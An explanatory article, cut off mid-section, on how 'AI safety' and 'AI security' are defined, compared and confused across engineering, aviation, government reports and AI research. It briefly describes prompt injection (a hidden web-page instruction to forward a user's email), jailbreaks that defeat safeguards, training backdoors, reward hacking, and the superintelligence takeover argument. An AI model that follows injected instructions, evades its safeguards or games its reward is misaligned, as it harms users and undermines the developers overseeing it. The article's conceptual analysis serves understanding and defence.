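# AI Safety and AI Security: How the Two Terms and Fields Differ, Overlap and Are Confused

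## What do safety and security mean outside AI?

AI safety and AI security both refer to work to prevent harm involving artificial intelligence. People sometimes use the terms as synonyms, as opposites, or with one as part of the other. In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing unintended harm from an AI system, such as accidents and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals or behaving in ways its developers did not intend). In its broad sense, it means preventing any serious harm from AI, including misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. AI security often means system security, the protection of AI models, data and infrastructure from attack, theft and tampering. Governments also use the word "security" to mean national security, the protection of a state and its people from threats such as weapons, hostile states and serious crime.

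The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the risks of advanced AI, defines safety to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Under that definition, a criminal getting a chatbot to write malicious software is a safety problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) quotes the definition and proposes a different one, under which the same act is a security problem because it is deliberate.

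Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe a hypothetical case in which such a difference could lead to bad rules. Academics call for "AI safety" regulation and assume it covers attacks on AI systems. Policymakers who are used to separating safety from security read the phrase narrowly and leave attacks out of the discussion. They have good reason to read it that way, because aviation, nuclear energy, chemistry and power grids all had separate notions of safety and security well before anyone applied the words to AI.

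### Safety as acceptable risk

Engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) treats this as the dominant definition in industry, though not the only one. Harm here means harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a rare explosion and a frequent minor burn may both need attention. Engineers can rarely reduce a risk to zero, so they consider a system safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. What counts as acceptable varies by industry and is partly a value judgement.

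This idea underlies IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable electronic systems, and ISO 26262, which adapts that standard for cars. Menon and Vidalis of the University of Hertfordshire explain that engineers in the United Kingdom must reduce a system's safety risk until it is "As Low As Reasonably Practicable", which leaves them some freedom in how they reduce it.

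Much here depends on being able to estimate likelihood. A manufacturer can test ten thousand valves, count the failures and expect the next valve to behave much like the others.

### Security and the adversary

The word "security" had a political meaning before it had a technical one. In a thesis on how safety and security work in practice, Glesner traces the modern usage to international relations, particularly the "security of nations" at issue in the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia. Security long remained closely tied to defending the state. Until the end of the Cold War, civilian industries dealt with it mainly to the extent that they contributed to a country's military defence, according to Bieder and Pettersen Gould in *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020). Concern about sabotage and terrorism then grew, and after the 11 September 2001 attacks it became a much larger part of how governments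 and companies managed hazardous industries.

In computing, security has a more exact meaning, which Lin and colleagues set out through three elements. An asset is something of value, such as a database. An adversary is someone who deliberately tries to make a system fail or to exploit it. A vulnerability is a weakness that the adversary can use. A flaw in a program that nobody could exploit is a defect but not a vulnerability.

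Security specialists sort what they are protecting into confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a hospital's patient records breaches their confidentiality, because someone without permission can now read them. An intruder who changes the blood type listed in a record breaches its integrity. A gang that locks the records and demands a ransom breaches their availability, because doctors cannot get at them when they need them. An attack can breach one of the three without the others, as when the gang locks the records without reading them.

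### Why a defence against accidents can fail against an attacker

An example from computer networking, used by Lin and colleagues, shows how much difference an adversary makes. Alice sends Bob a message over a line that sometimes garbles it. She attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message by a public rule, so that Bob can check for errors. Real networks use more elaborate rules, such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), but the rule in this illustration is to add up the digits of the message and keep the last digit of the total.

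1. Alice wants to send 417. The digits add up to 12, so Alice sends 417 with the checksum 2.
2. Noise on the line turns the 1 into a 6, and Bob receives 467 with the checksum 2.
3. Bob adds up the digits and gets 17, which gives 7. Since 7 is not 2, Bob throws the message away and asks for it again.

If Eve is on the line and wants Bob to receive 900, she adds up the digits, gets 9, and sends him 900 with the checksum 9. Bob does the same sum, finds that it matches, and accepts the forgery.

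Alice sends a message *m* with *S* = CRC(*m*), and Bob accepts a received message *m′* if CRC(*m′*) = *S*. Eve picks a message *m\**, computes CRC(*m\**) and sends both, so Bob's test succeeds. A longer checksum does not help. With a good 32-bit checksum, a completely scrambled message passes about once in 4.3 billion tries (2³²), but Eve's passes every time because the rule for computing the checksum is public.

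Alice needs a message authentication code. She calculates it from the message *m* and a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold, so that *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), and Bob repeats the calculation with the same key. Eve can still write a new message, but she cannot work out the matching code without *k*. Cryptographers design these functions so that even a large collection of genuine messages and their codes gives a forger no practical help.

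The code detects errors caused by random noise too, so in this case the defence against the attacker also works against accidents. But it protects only the message's integrity. Eve can still cut the line, and she can read the message unless Alice encrypts it.

The one-in-4.3-billion figure correctly describes noise, but it is no use for predicting what Eve will do. The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, as is usual in safety. *The Notion of Security Risk* argues that this definition doesn't suit security, because probability itself is misplaced there. That is probably too strong, since in practice people in security do estimate how likely an attack is. Blokland and Reniers make a more moderate argument in a chapter of the collection edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould. Accidents repeat themselves, so safety researchers can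 build on statistics, but attackers keep inventing new methods, which makes past frequencies a poorer guide to what they will do next. Blokland and Reniers suggest game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, as one alternative. This difference between accidents and attacks is also why security testers tend to look for the worst case, while safety testers can often work with averages.

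### Two systems of rules in aviation

In civil aviation, governments have built institutions around the distinction between safety and security. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight, issues them in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. ICAO first adopted security standards in March 1974 and made them Annex 17. They cover "unlawful interference", which includes hijacking and sabotage. The current text, ICAO's *Annex 17* (2022), covers airport access, passenger and baggage checks, and cyber threats, and has its own provisions on a responsible national authority, training and quality control.

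ICAO covers safety management in a different annex, *Annex 19* (2013), which brought together rules on national safety programmes, safety management systems and the collection and exchange of safety data. A glossary on Uniting Aviation, ICAO's news site, describes safety as a state in which the risks of flying are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", which is close to the engineers' definition.

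Aviation's safety and security rules handle information in nearly opposite ways. Safety staff want reports of errors and near misses to circulate so that other airlines can learn from them. ICAO restricts its detailed security manual, which would be useful to a hijacker. Bieder and Pettersen Gould write that security screeners and safety personnel at airports have different training, use different technologies and "operate in completely different ways". The United States created a new agency for security, the Transportation Security Administration, in November 2001. Some regulators have since moved toward combining safety and security. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, for example, has been adding security to its work.

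Nuclear power has a similar history. According to Qi and colleagues, governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, so the two fields developed different laws and different habits of sharing information. They report that these differences had grown enough by 2023 for the International Atomic Energy Agency to suggest that the two communities would gain from working together more.

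Separate safety and security staff and rules can also interfere with each other. Airlines reinforced and locked their cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) cites the locked door as a case where the two aims conflict. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside. Karanikas finds it strange that investigators handled the crash as a safety event even though the co-pilot caused it deliberately. ICAO's 2013 definition of an accident may partly explain why they did. It excludes injuries "inflicted by other persons" but includes serious damage to the aircraft, with no exception for intentional damage.

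### Where the older literature drew the line

Attempts to say what separates the two words go back decades. Burns, McDermid and Dobson published "On the meaning of safety and security" in *The Computer Journal* in 1992. In Karanikas's summary, they classified an event by whether anyone intended its adverse consequences: if so it belonged to security, and if not, to safety. Other writers looked at the direction of the harm. On their view safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, and security keeps the surroundings from harming the system. (Applied to AI, these two ideas become what may be called the intent rule and the protection rule.)

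Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, combined the two. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. A typical security risk is malicious, starts in the environment and harms the system, while a typical safety risk is accidental, starts in the system and harms the environment. They wanted a common reference for people who protect critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines work on the same plant and may not notice that they use the words differently. When they mapped the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto the framework, they found "inconsistencies and overlaps".

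The trouble is easy to see once the two distinctions cross. Heinz Wipf, writing on aviation in the same collection as Blokland and Reniers, drew a similar two-by-two matrix of threats and found that two of its cells had no name. With examples filled in, it looks roughly like this:

| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Danger starts outside the system | Security: a hijacker takes over an aircraft | No settled name: a tsunami floods a nuclear plant |
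| Danger starts inside the system | No settled name: a co-pilot crashes the aircraft | Safety: an engine fails |

Most people would call the tsunami a safety matter and the co-pilot a security matter, which suggests that intent matters more than direction. Glesner reports that academic usage has moved the same way, gradually shifting from classifying dangers by their origin to classifying them by whether they are malicious.

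The intent test works only when applied to the outcome rather than the action. Karanikas points out that many accidents begin with a deliberate action that later proves to be a mistake. A technician who skips a check to save time intends to skip the check but not to cause a fire. Even with that restriction, "safety" and "security" can swap meanings from one field to another, as Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou observed in a 2013 paper quoted by Glesner. They gave nuclear security and electrical security as their example and concluded that no absolute definitions exist. To a grid engineer, a "secure" network is commonly one that keeps running when a line or generator suddenly fails, which in most industries would be nearer to safety.

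Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between safety and security. In a chapter for Bieder and Pettersen Gould, she defines safety as freedom from losses of any kind that matter to the people responsible for a system. This covers losses from any cause, so it includes security. Her example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. An operator might speed up a centrifuge because a broken sensor gave a false reading, or because an attacker faked the reading. A mechanical speed limiter prevents the damage in both cases, and the engineer who fits it doesn't need to know which will happen. In *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) also judged that treating the two as separate disciplines was becoming untenable,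 for the reason given in their subtitle.

Leveson is right about the limiter, but it is a favourable case. It works against the attacker because it is a physical part that false data cannot affect. Alice's first checksum also prevents a loss, a corrupted message, but it fails against Eve because she can change the checksum along with the message. So an engineer can sometimes ignore intent, but only after checking what an adversary could alter, and that check is security work.

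### Where AI systems fit

Some problems with AI systems fit these older categories well. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. They are an asset in the ordinary sense, and stealing them breaches confidentiality much as stealing patient records does. Prompt injection is also fairly close to a conventional attack. An attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, to make it act for someone other than its user. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward the user's email to a stranger.

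A jailbreak is harder to classify as a safety or security problem. It is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, which are meant to stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The adversary may be a paying customer who is authorized to use the system. A jailbreak doesn't steal the model's weights and need not leak any data, and anyone harmed is likely to be a third party who has never used the model.

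## What have people meant by AI safety and AI security?

Whether a jailbreak counts as a safety problem depends on what "AI safety" means, and that has changed several times. Lin and colleagues trace the discussion to the mid-2000s, when the main worry was superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI" for superintelligent systems that reliably act on human values. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a much larger audience, arguing that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals.

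In these arguments, the machine itself could endanger people, even if no hacker broke into it and no criminal misused it. Cybersecurity specialists, by contrast, worked to protect computers from people. The early writers on AI safety also had no past failures from which to estimate the risk.

### Safety as the prevention of accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the phrase closer to ordinary engineering. The researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted problems that people in machine learning could start experimenting on. They thought bringing in superintelligence was unnecessary and tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind but the resulting system produces "harmful and unexpected results".

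"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong, using the example of an office cleaning robot. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it earns reward only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (a side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision (reward hacking). In other cases, the designer knows what the robot should do but can't check often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people don't want to be asked about every object on the floor. Even with the right objective, the learning can go wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring habits that were harmless in an office to a factory floor, where they could be dangerous.

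None of this involves an enemy. Toward the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues list related problems that also deserve work, including privacy, fairness, security and "abuse", which most people would now call misuse. A footnote distinguishes the last two. Fooling a face recognition system is a security problem, because the criminal is attacking a legitimate AI system. Training a "smart hacker" system to break into websites is abuse, because the criminal controls the AI that does the attacking.

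By 2016, accidents, attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI systems had separate names. Much of the later disagreement about AI safety is over how many of these the term should cover.

### How attacks and misuse came into safety

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) put all of them under safety. ("ML" is machine learning.) Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper, so the difference between the papers was not a dispute between separate groups.

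"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness includes coping with rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. It also includes adversarial robustness, which means withstanding an attacker who alters an input to make the model fail. Monitoring includes looking for malicious users and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face recognition system with a backdoor might admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment means getting models to pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety deals with the setting in which people use AI, and includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

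Hendrycks and colleagues had technical reasons for this grouping. They suggested that a model built to withstand the worst input an adversary can devise may also cope better with the worst input that arises by chance. They also pointed out that an AI system can behave like an attacker toward its own training objective. Developers often can't write down what they want, so they train a system to score well on a substitute, or proxy. In one boat racing game, a system got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and crashing into other boats. When the proxy is itself a neural network that estimates what people want, training rewards the system for finding and exploiting that network's errors. The developer therefore needs a network that can withstand such a search, even though no human intends harm.

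That is a good argument for studying attacks and accidents together, because reward hacking was one of the accidents on the 2016 list and the remedy comes partly from research on attacks. Another of their arguments is weaker. They note that poor cybersecurity makes AI unsafe, because attackers could take control of an autonomous system by breaking into the ordinary software around it. This is true, but it doesn't make cybersecurity part of AI safety, just as a hospital's need for reliable power doesn't make electrical engineering a branch of medicine.

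Treating attacks as a safety issue can also mislead people about what a test has measured. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes this point about evaluations of large language models, some of which explore what harm a model could do without measuring how well it resists hostile inputs. If "safe" is supposed to include resistance to attack, people may wrongly take a good result on such a test as evidence that the model has that resistance.

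Qi and colleagues report that some definitions from the security community instead include AI safety within AI security.

### The UK definitions of 2023

Governments took up the phrase in 2023, and the United Kingdom gave it one of the widest official definitions. In November of that year it announced a new AI Safety Institute in a policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper acknowledges "debate and disagreement" over several key terms and offers working definitions, which compare as follows:

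| | AI safety | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI | Protecting AI models, and systems that contain AI, from attacks |
| The cause | "deliberate or accidental" | Malicious actors |
| Who or what suffers | Individuals, groups, organisations, nations or the whole world | AI systems, information about them and related assets |
| The damage | Physical, psychological, social, economic and other harms | Disruption, damage, theft or unauthorised leaks |

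These definitions differ mainly in what is harmed, not in whether the harm is deliberate, since AI safety covers both accidents and attacks. If a thief steals a model's weights and uses the model to help design a chemical weapon, the theft is a matter of AI security and the weapon is a matter of AI safety, even though both acts are deliberate.

The UK government said that both safety and security were in the institute's scope, and it named four areas for early testing. One was "dual-use capabilities", which malicious people could use for cybercrime or weapons. Another was societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The other two were safeguards and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively constrain an AI system.

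The government also discussed national security under the heading of safety. The institute would draw on experts from the defence and national security community, and the government argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The definition of "AI security", however, doesn't mention the nation. By 14 February 2025 the government was using "security" in a different sense. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) recounts that the government renamed the institute that day, with an emphasis on national security and crime.

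### The International AI Safety Report

The same policy paper announced an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report became the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Its glossary defines safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, such as giving users dangerous information, being used for nefarious purposes, or having costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

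The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines safety differently, as the property of "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Misuse, which was one example in a list in 2025, is now one of two named causes. The new definition refers to harm rather than outputs, which suits AI agents better because they can do damage by acting as well as by producing text. The word "unlikely" also brings the definition a little closer to the engineers' idea of acceptable risk, though the glossary gives no threshold.

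The entry for robustness changed in the same direction. In 2025 it meant behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The 2026 entry adds that this includes withstanding malicious users' attempts to make the system act harmfully. Under this definition, resisting jailbreaks is therefore part of behaving safely.

Both editions define security the same way, as the property of "being resilient to technical interference". This is system security, and the examples given are cyberattacks and leaks of a model's source code. Source code is a slightly odd example, because a thief would need the weights to run the model.

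The 2026 report goes somewhat beyond its own definition of safety. Besides malicious use and malfunctions, it covers "systemic risks", such as job losses and the weakening of people's ability to think and decide for themselves. A company that replaces its translators with an AI system isn't misusing it, and the system isn't malfunctioning, so the lost jobs fall outside the glossary's definition of a safety problem.

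In another respect the report became narrower, because the 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. So they left these topics out to divide up the work, without ruling that bias has nothing to do with safety.

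### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli call this kind of widening "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of words connected with harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against less powerful children. The word later expanded to include milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts (which Haslam calls vertical creep), and different kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online (horizontal creep).

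To show that the same thing has happened to "safety", Fearnley and Habli start with the usual definition in safety science, which focuses on health, property and the environment.

They find horizontal creep in two places, systemic injustice and existential risk. Systemic injustice is unfairness that social structures sustain, such as discrimination by a hiring system trained on biased data. Their evidence of this creep includes the UK's list of societal impacts and a 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which asked for an "expansive" definition of AI safety and counted poor labour practices in the AI supply chain among the harms. Existential risk includes human extinction and the loss of humanity's power to shape its own future.

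Vertical creep concerns human health. Safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injury as a harm, and they design cockpits to avoid overloading a pilot's attention. AI safety researchers now also study milder effects on mood and emotion, and some have proposed adding a mental health benchmark to safety tests for language models. Fearnley and Habli link this to a real change in the technology. A nuclear power station was a largely closed system with known ways of failing, but a chatbot can hold personal conversations with millions of people, some of them already lonely or depressed.

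The argument works better for bias and emotional wellbeing than for existential risk. Haslam described words whose meaning spread over time, but concern about superintelligence was there near the beginning of AI safety, before Amodei and colleagues wrote about cleaning robots, so the field didn't creep toward it. Existential risk looks like an expansion only because the comparison starts from another discipline. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this in a footnote, where they say they are also comparing safety in general with AI safety. They say less about the change from accidents to deliberate attacks, although that is also horizontal creep by their own standard.

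They don't decide whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they see two benefits. The first is better risk management. People who assess AI often look only at technical matters such as data quality and model design, and a wider idea of safety encourages them to look at users and institutions as well. The second is clearer safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began using them more than sixty years ago. When "safety" can refer to many kinds of harm, developers have to say which ones they considered and for whom they reduced the risk, though they would have less to explain if the word were less vague.

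People in the field also quarrel over what "safety" should cover. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti drew a comparison with workplace safety, suggesting that people would find it strange if the US agency that protects workers from physical harm also had to prevent discrimination and find new roles for laid-off workers. Some researchers keep their distance from the "AI safety" community because they associate existential risk with effective altruism and longtermism, movements they don't want to join.

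Using "safety" vaguely also makes "safetywashing" easier, which means presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops being useful in practice. They also think a strictly traditional definition would miss real harm, and they ask people to state which definition they are using.

### Do bias and social harm count as safety?

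The case for a wide scope rests partly on real failures and predates the government institutes' argument over names. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the accident categories from the 2016 paper, found real cases that seemed to fit them, and asked what had gone wrong.

Two of the cases are fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida after failing to tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but relied too heavily on the automation. In both cases people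 failed to make good use of an existing safety measure.

These crashes show that researchers should look at companies and drivers as well as algorithms, but not that safety should include bias or privacy. The harm was death on the road, which safety engineers already count as a safety problem.

Subscribers sued Netflix because the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its film recommendations, had exposed private records. Raji and Dobbe use the case to criticise the accident definition, which measures failure against what the designer intended. Designers sometimes knowingly pursue goals that harm other people. Raji and Dobbe also mention harms that come from making AI at all, such as low pay for the people who label disturbing images, the collection of millions of faces for face recognition, and the energy that training requires. They want the people affected by an AI system to have a say in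 its safety requirements.

In their fourth case, the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained Watson on official guidelines and journal articles. Doctors later changed how they treated lung cancer after a trial of a new drug in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Watson could not adjust its advice based on so few cases. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some uses are a poor fit for machine learning.

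Four cases chosen to match the categories can't show how common such failures are. But the Netflix example does show a gap between the narrow terms. If a company knowingly builds a product that harms people, neither narrow AI safety nor system security covers the harm, because it isn't an accident and nobody has attacked the system. Dobbe has continued to argue for a wider view, most recently in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the 2025 international report.

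The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a similar position in *What Is AI Safety?* by asking what concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They argue that AI safety is the attempt to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, so bias, misinformation and privacy belong to the field as much as catastrophe does. They reject defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering. In their view, people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

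Others doubt that the term covers this much in practice. *AI Safety* (2024), a critique of official enthusiasm for the term, warns that the term draws attention to visible harm. A system could gradually disadvantage a whole group of people and still pass as "safe AI", because safety as governments present it doesn't seem to require the transparency needed to reveal such harm. Qi and colleagues report that members of a panel convened by the US National AI Advisory Committee argued over the scope of the US safety institute. Some worried about expanding the definition of AI safety, and others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a wider scope.

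Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is close to ordinary English, in which a product that does people any kind of harm is unsafe. It is also close to what the UK government wrote in 2023. But an institute with a limited budget can't use it to decide what to work on. Albergotti's objection is mostly about that decision, which an institute can make without redefining "safety".

### Three senses of "AI security"

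"AI security" has a shorter history than "AI safety", but it is at least as ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the term may refer to protecting AI systems from cyber threats or to the implications of advanced AI for national security. People also use it to describe AI as a tool of defence.

**System security.** By February 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was promoting a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which supported defences against adversarial attacks on AI systems. Although a defence agency funded it, its subject was system security because it aimed to protect the AI. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered grants for "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems" but, as Qi and colleagues note, explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. A researcher who used "safety" in the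 same sense as Hendrycks and colleagues could therefore have written an ineligible proposal.

Technology companies mostly use this sense too, though they disagree about the details. The networking equipment maker Cisco (2025) bases AI security on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and adds accountability. It defines AI safety as helping to make systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, says that safety covers undesirable behaviour such as bias and hallucination (false information that a model presents as fact), and security covers "adversarial threats and misuse". Both companies treat unfairness as a safety issue. But NVIDIA assigns misuse to security, while the international report assigns it to safety.

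*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) starts from a more abstract definition of security that is common in computing. A security policy divides the possible states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones, and whatever enforces that division is a security mechanism. On this definition, a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes has built a security mechanism. The paper concludes that much of what AI developers and lawmakers call safety is really security, because it enforces limits chosen by the developer. It reasonably argues that a thousand successful refusals show that a limit is holding, but not how much risk remains once people are using the whole system.

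**National security.** In this sense, security means protecting a country. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (March 2025) proposes a legal system for dealing with AI incidents after a product's release, so that a US government agency can spot threats and respond quickly. It introduces the term "security-critical" for sectors that pose extreme risks to national security, and applies it to frontier AI development, civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research. Engineers would usually call nuclear power and aviation "safety-critical", so either term can describe the same industries.

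*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses "security" almost entirely to mean defence planning, rather than measures such as protecting model weights. The paper compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose arrival led governments to reorganise their armed forces and scientific programmes around deterrence, and it calls for changes on a similar scale.

The two senses are still connected. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that armed forces that adopt general-purpose AI models also take on the models' vulnerabilities, including weaknesses in their supply chains. The paper argues that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards would damage national security, because a military system that fails by accident can be as dangerous as one an enemy has sabotaged.

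**AI used for defence.** In an early example from 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using machine learning to detect cyberattacks and patch insecure code. Here AI is the means of protection, and the software being protected may contain no AI.

One product can raise all three questions. An electricity company that uses a neural network to detect malicious software is using AI for defence. If an attacker disguises a program so that the network misses it, that is a problem of system security. If the attacker works for a foreign government and wants to shut down the grid, it is also a problem of national security. A company that advertises "AI security" might offer help with any one of these and have no expertise in the others.

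### Who uses which sense

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). According to Qi and colleagues, NIST recommends that work on safety learn from established fields such as transport and healthcare. For security, NIST refers to its own Cybersecurity Framework.

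NIST's entry for "safe" covers danger to human life, health, property or the environment, which is the traditional engineering list. Its entry for "secure and resilient" covers protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability from unauthorised access and use. This second entry extends beyond attacks, because a resilient system also copes with unexpected events such as a sudden rush of ordinary customers, which can bring down a service just as a hostile flood of traffic can. NIST deals with harmful bias separately, under fairness, so a system could be safe in NIST's sense and still discriminate.

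The table groups these uses by meaning. Some names appear more than once because they define both words.

| Word | Sense | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protecting humanity from superintelligent AI | Early writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom |
| Safety | Preventing unintended harm | Amodei and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
| Safety | Avoiding danger to life, health, property or the environment | NIST |
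| Safety | Preventing undesirable behaviour by AI systems, including bias | Cisco; NVIDIA, in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* |
| Safety | Preventing harm from both accidents and deliberate misuse | Hendrycks and colleagues; *International AI Safety Report*; Bengio and colleagues |
| Safety | Preventing harm of any kind, including social harm | UK government in 2023; Raji and Dobbe; Harding and Kirk-Giannini |
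| Security | Protecting AI systems from attack | Amodei and colleagues; UK government in 2023; *International AI Safety Report*; Bengio and colleagues; Cisco; NIST, which adds resilience |
| Security | Protecting AI systems from attack and preventing misuse | NVIDIA, in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* |
| Security | Protecting a country from threats that involve AI | *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*; *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* |
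| Security | Using AI to defend other systems | Hendrycks and colleagues, who call it "ML for Cybersecurity" and count it as part of safety |

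## What rule could separate the two, and does it hold in hard cases?

Researchers have proposed two main rules for telling AI safety from AI security, both adapted from older fields of engineering. The intent rule assigns unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. Under the protection rule, safety means protecting the world from the system, and security means protecting the system from the world. The two rules give the same answer in most everyday cases, and people often state them as if they were one.

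### The intent rule

Lin and colleagues give a full version of the intent rule for AI. They define a safe AI system as one that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents (systems that can act through tools such as email or a web browser), adopts both definitions.

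In an October 2025 talk on his work with colleagues, Zhiqiang Lin used the example of a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A patient who follows the advice suffers the same harm whatever caused it. If the cause is biased training data or a hallucination, it is a safety problem, and the developer needs to train the model better. If someone used a jailbreak or prompt injection to produce the advice, it is a security problem, and the developer needs to check and filter what goes into the model.

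Lin also compared two car incidents. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 was a safety failure, which called for better sensing and fail-safe mechanisms. In 2015, hackers took control of a Jeep's steering and brakes over the internet, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. That was a security failure, and the remedies were to isolate the car's network and secure its software updates, since better sensing would not have kept the hackers out.

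In a world where nobody wished anyone harm, Lin said, security would be unnecessary. Safety would still matter, because a bridge can collapse without anyone wanting it to.

The intent rule is most useful for deciding how to test a system, because an attacker can deliberately trigger an error that would rarely happen by chance, as Eve did with Alice's checksum. Qi and colleagues recommend judging safeguards separately with and without an adversary. A safeguard that attackers can defeat may still be worth keeping because it prevents accidents. For example, training a language model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks can defeat the training. The paper cites a similar result from image recognition, where a defence that attackers had learned to bypass still helped a model cope with ordinary image corruption.

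Intent comes in degrees, however. Lin's talk placed failures on a spectrum from pure accident to pure attack, with hardware faults near one end and targeted attacks at the other. Negligence, such as poor maintenance, is in the middle. A company that puts off a repair for years doesn't intend the resulting accident, but it is partly responsible for it.

### The protection rule

Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as protecting the system from "malicious external actors". According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish the two purely by the direction of the harm in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drawing on experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control.

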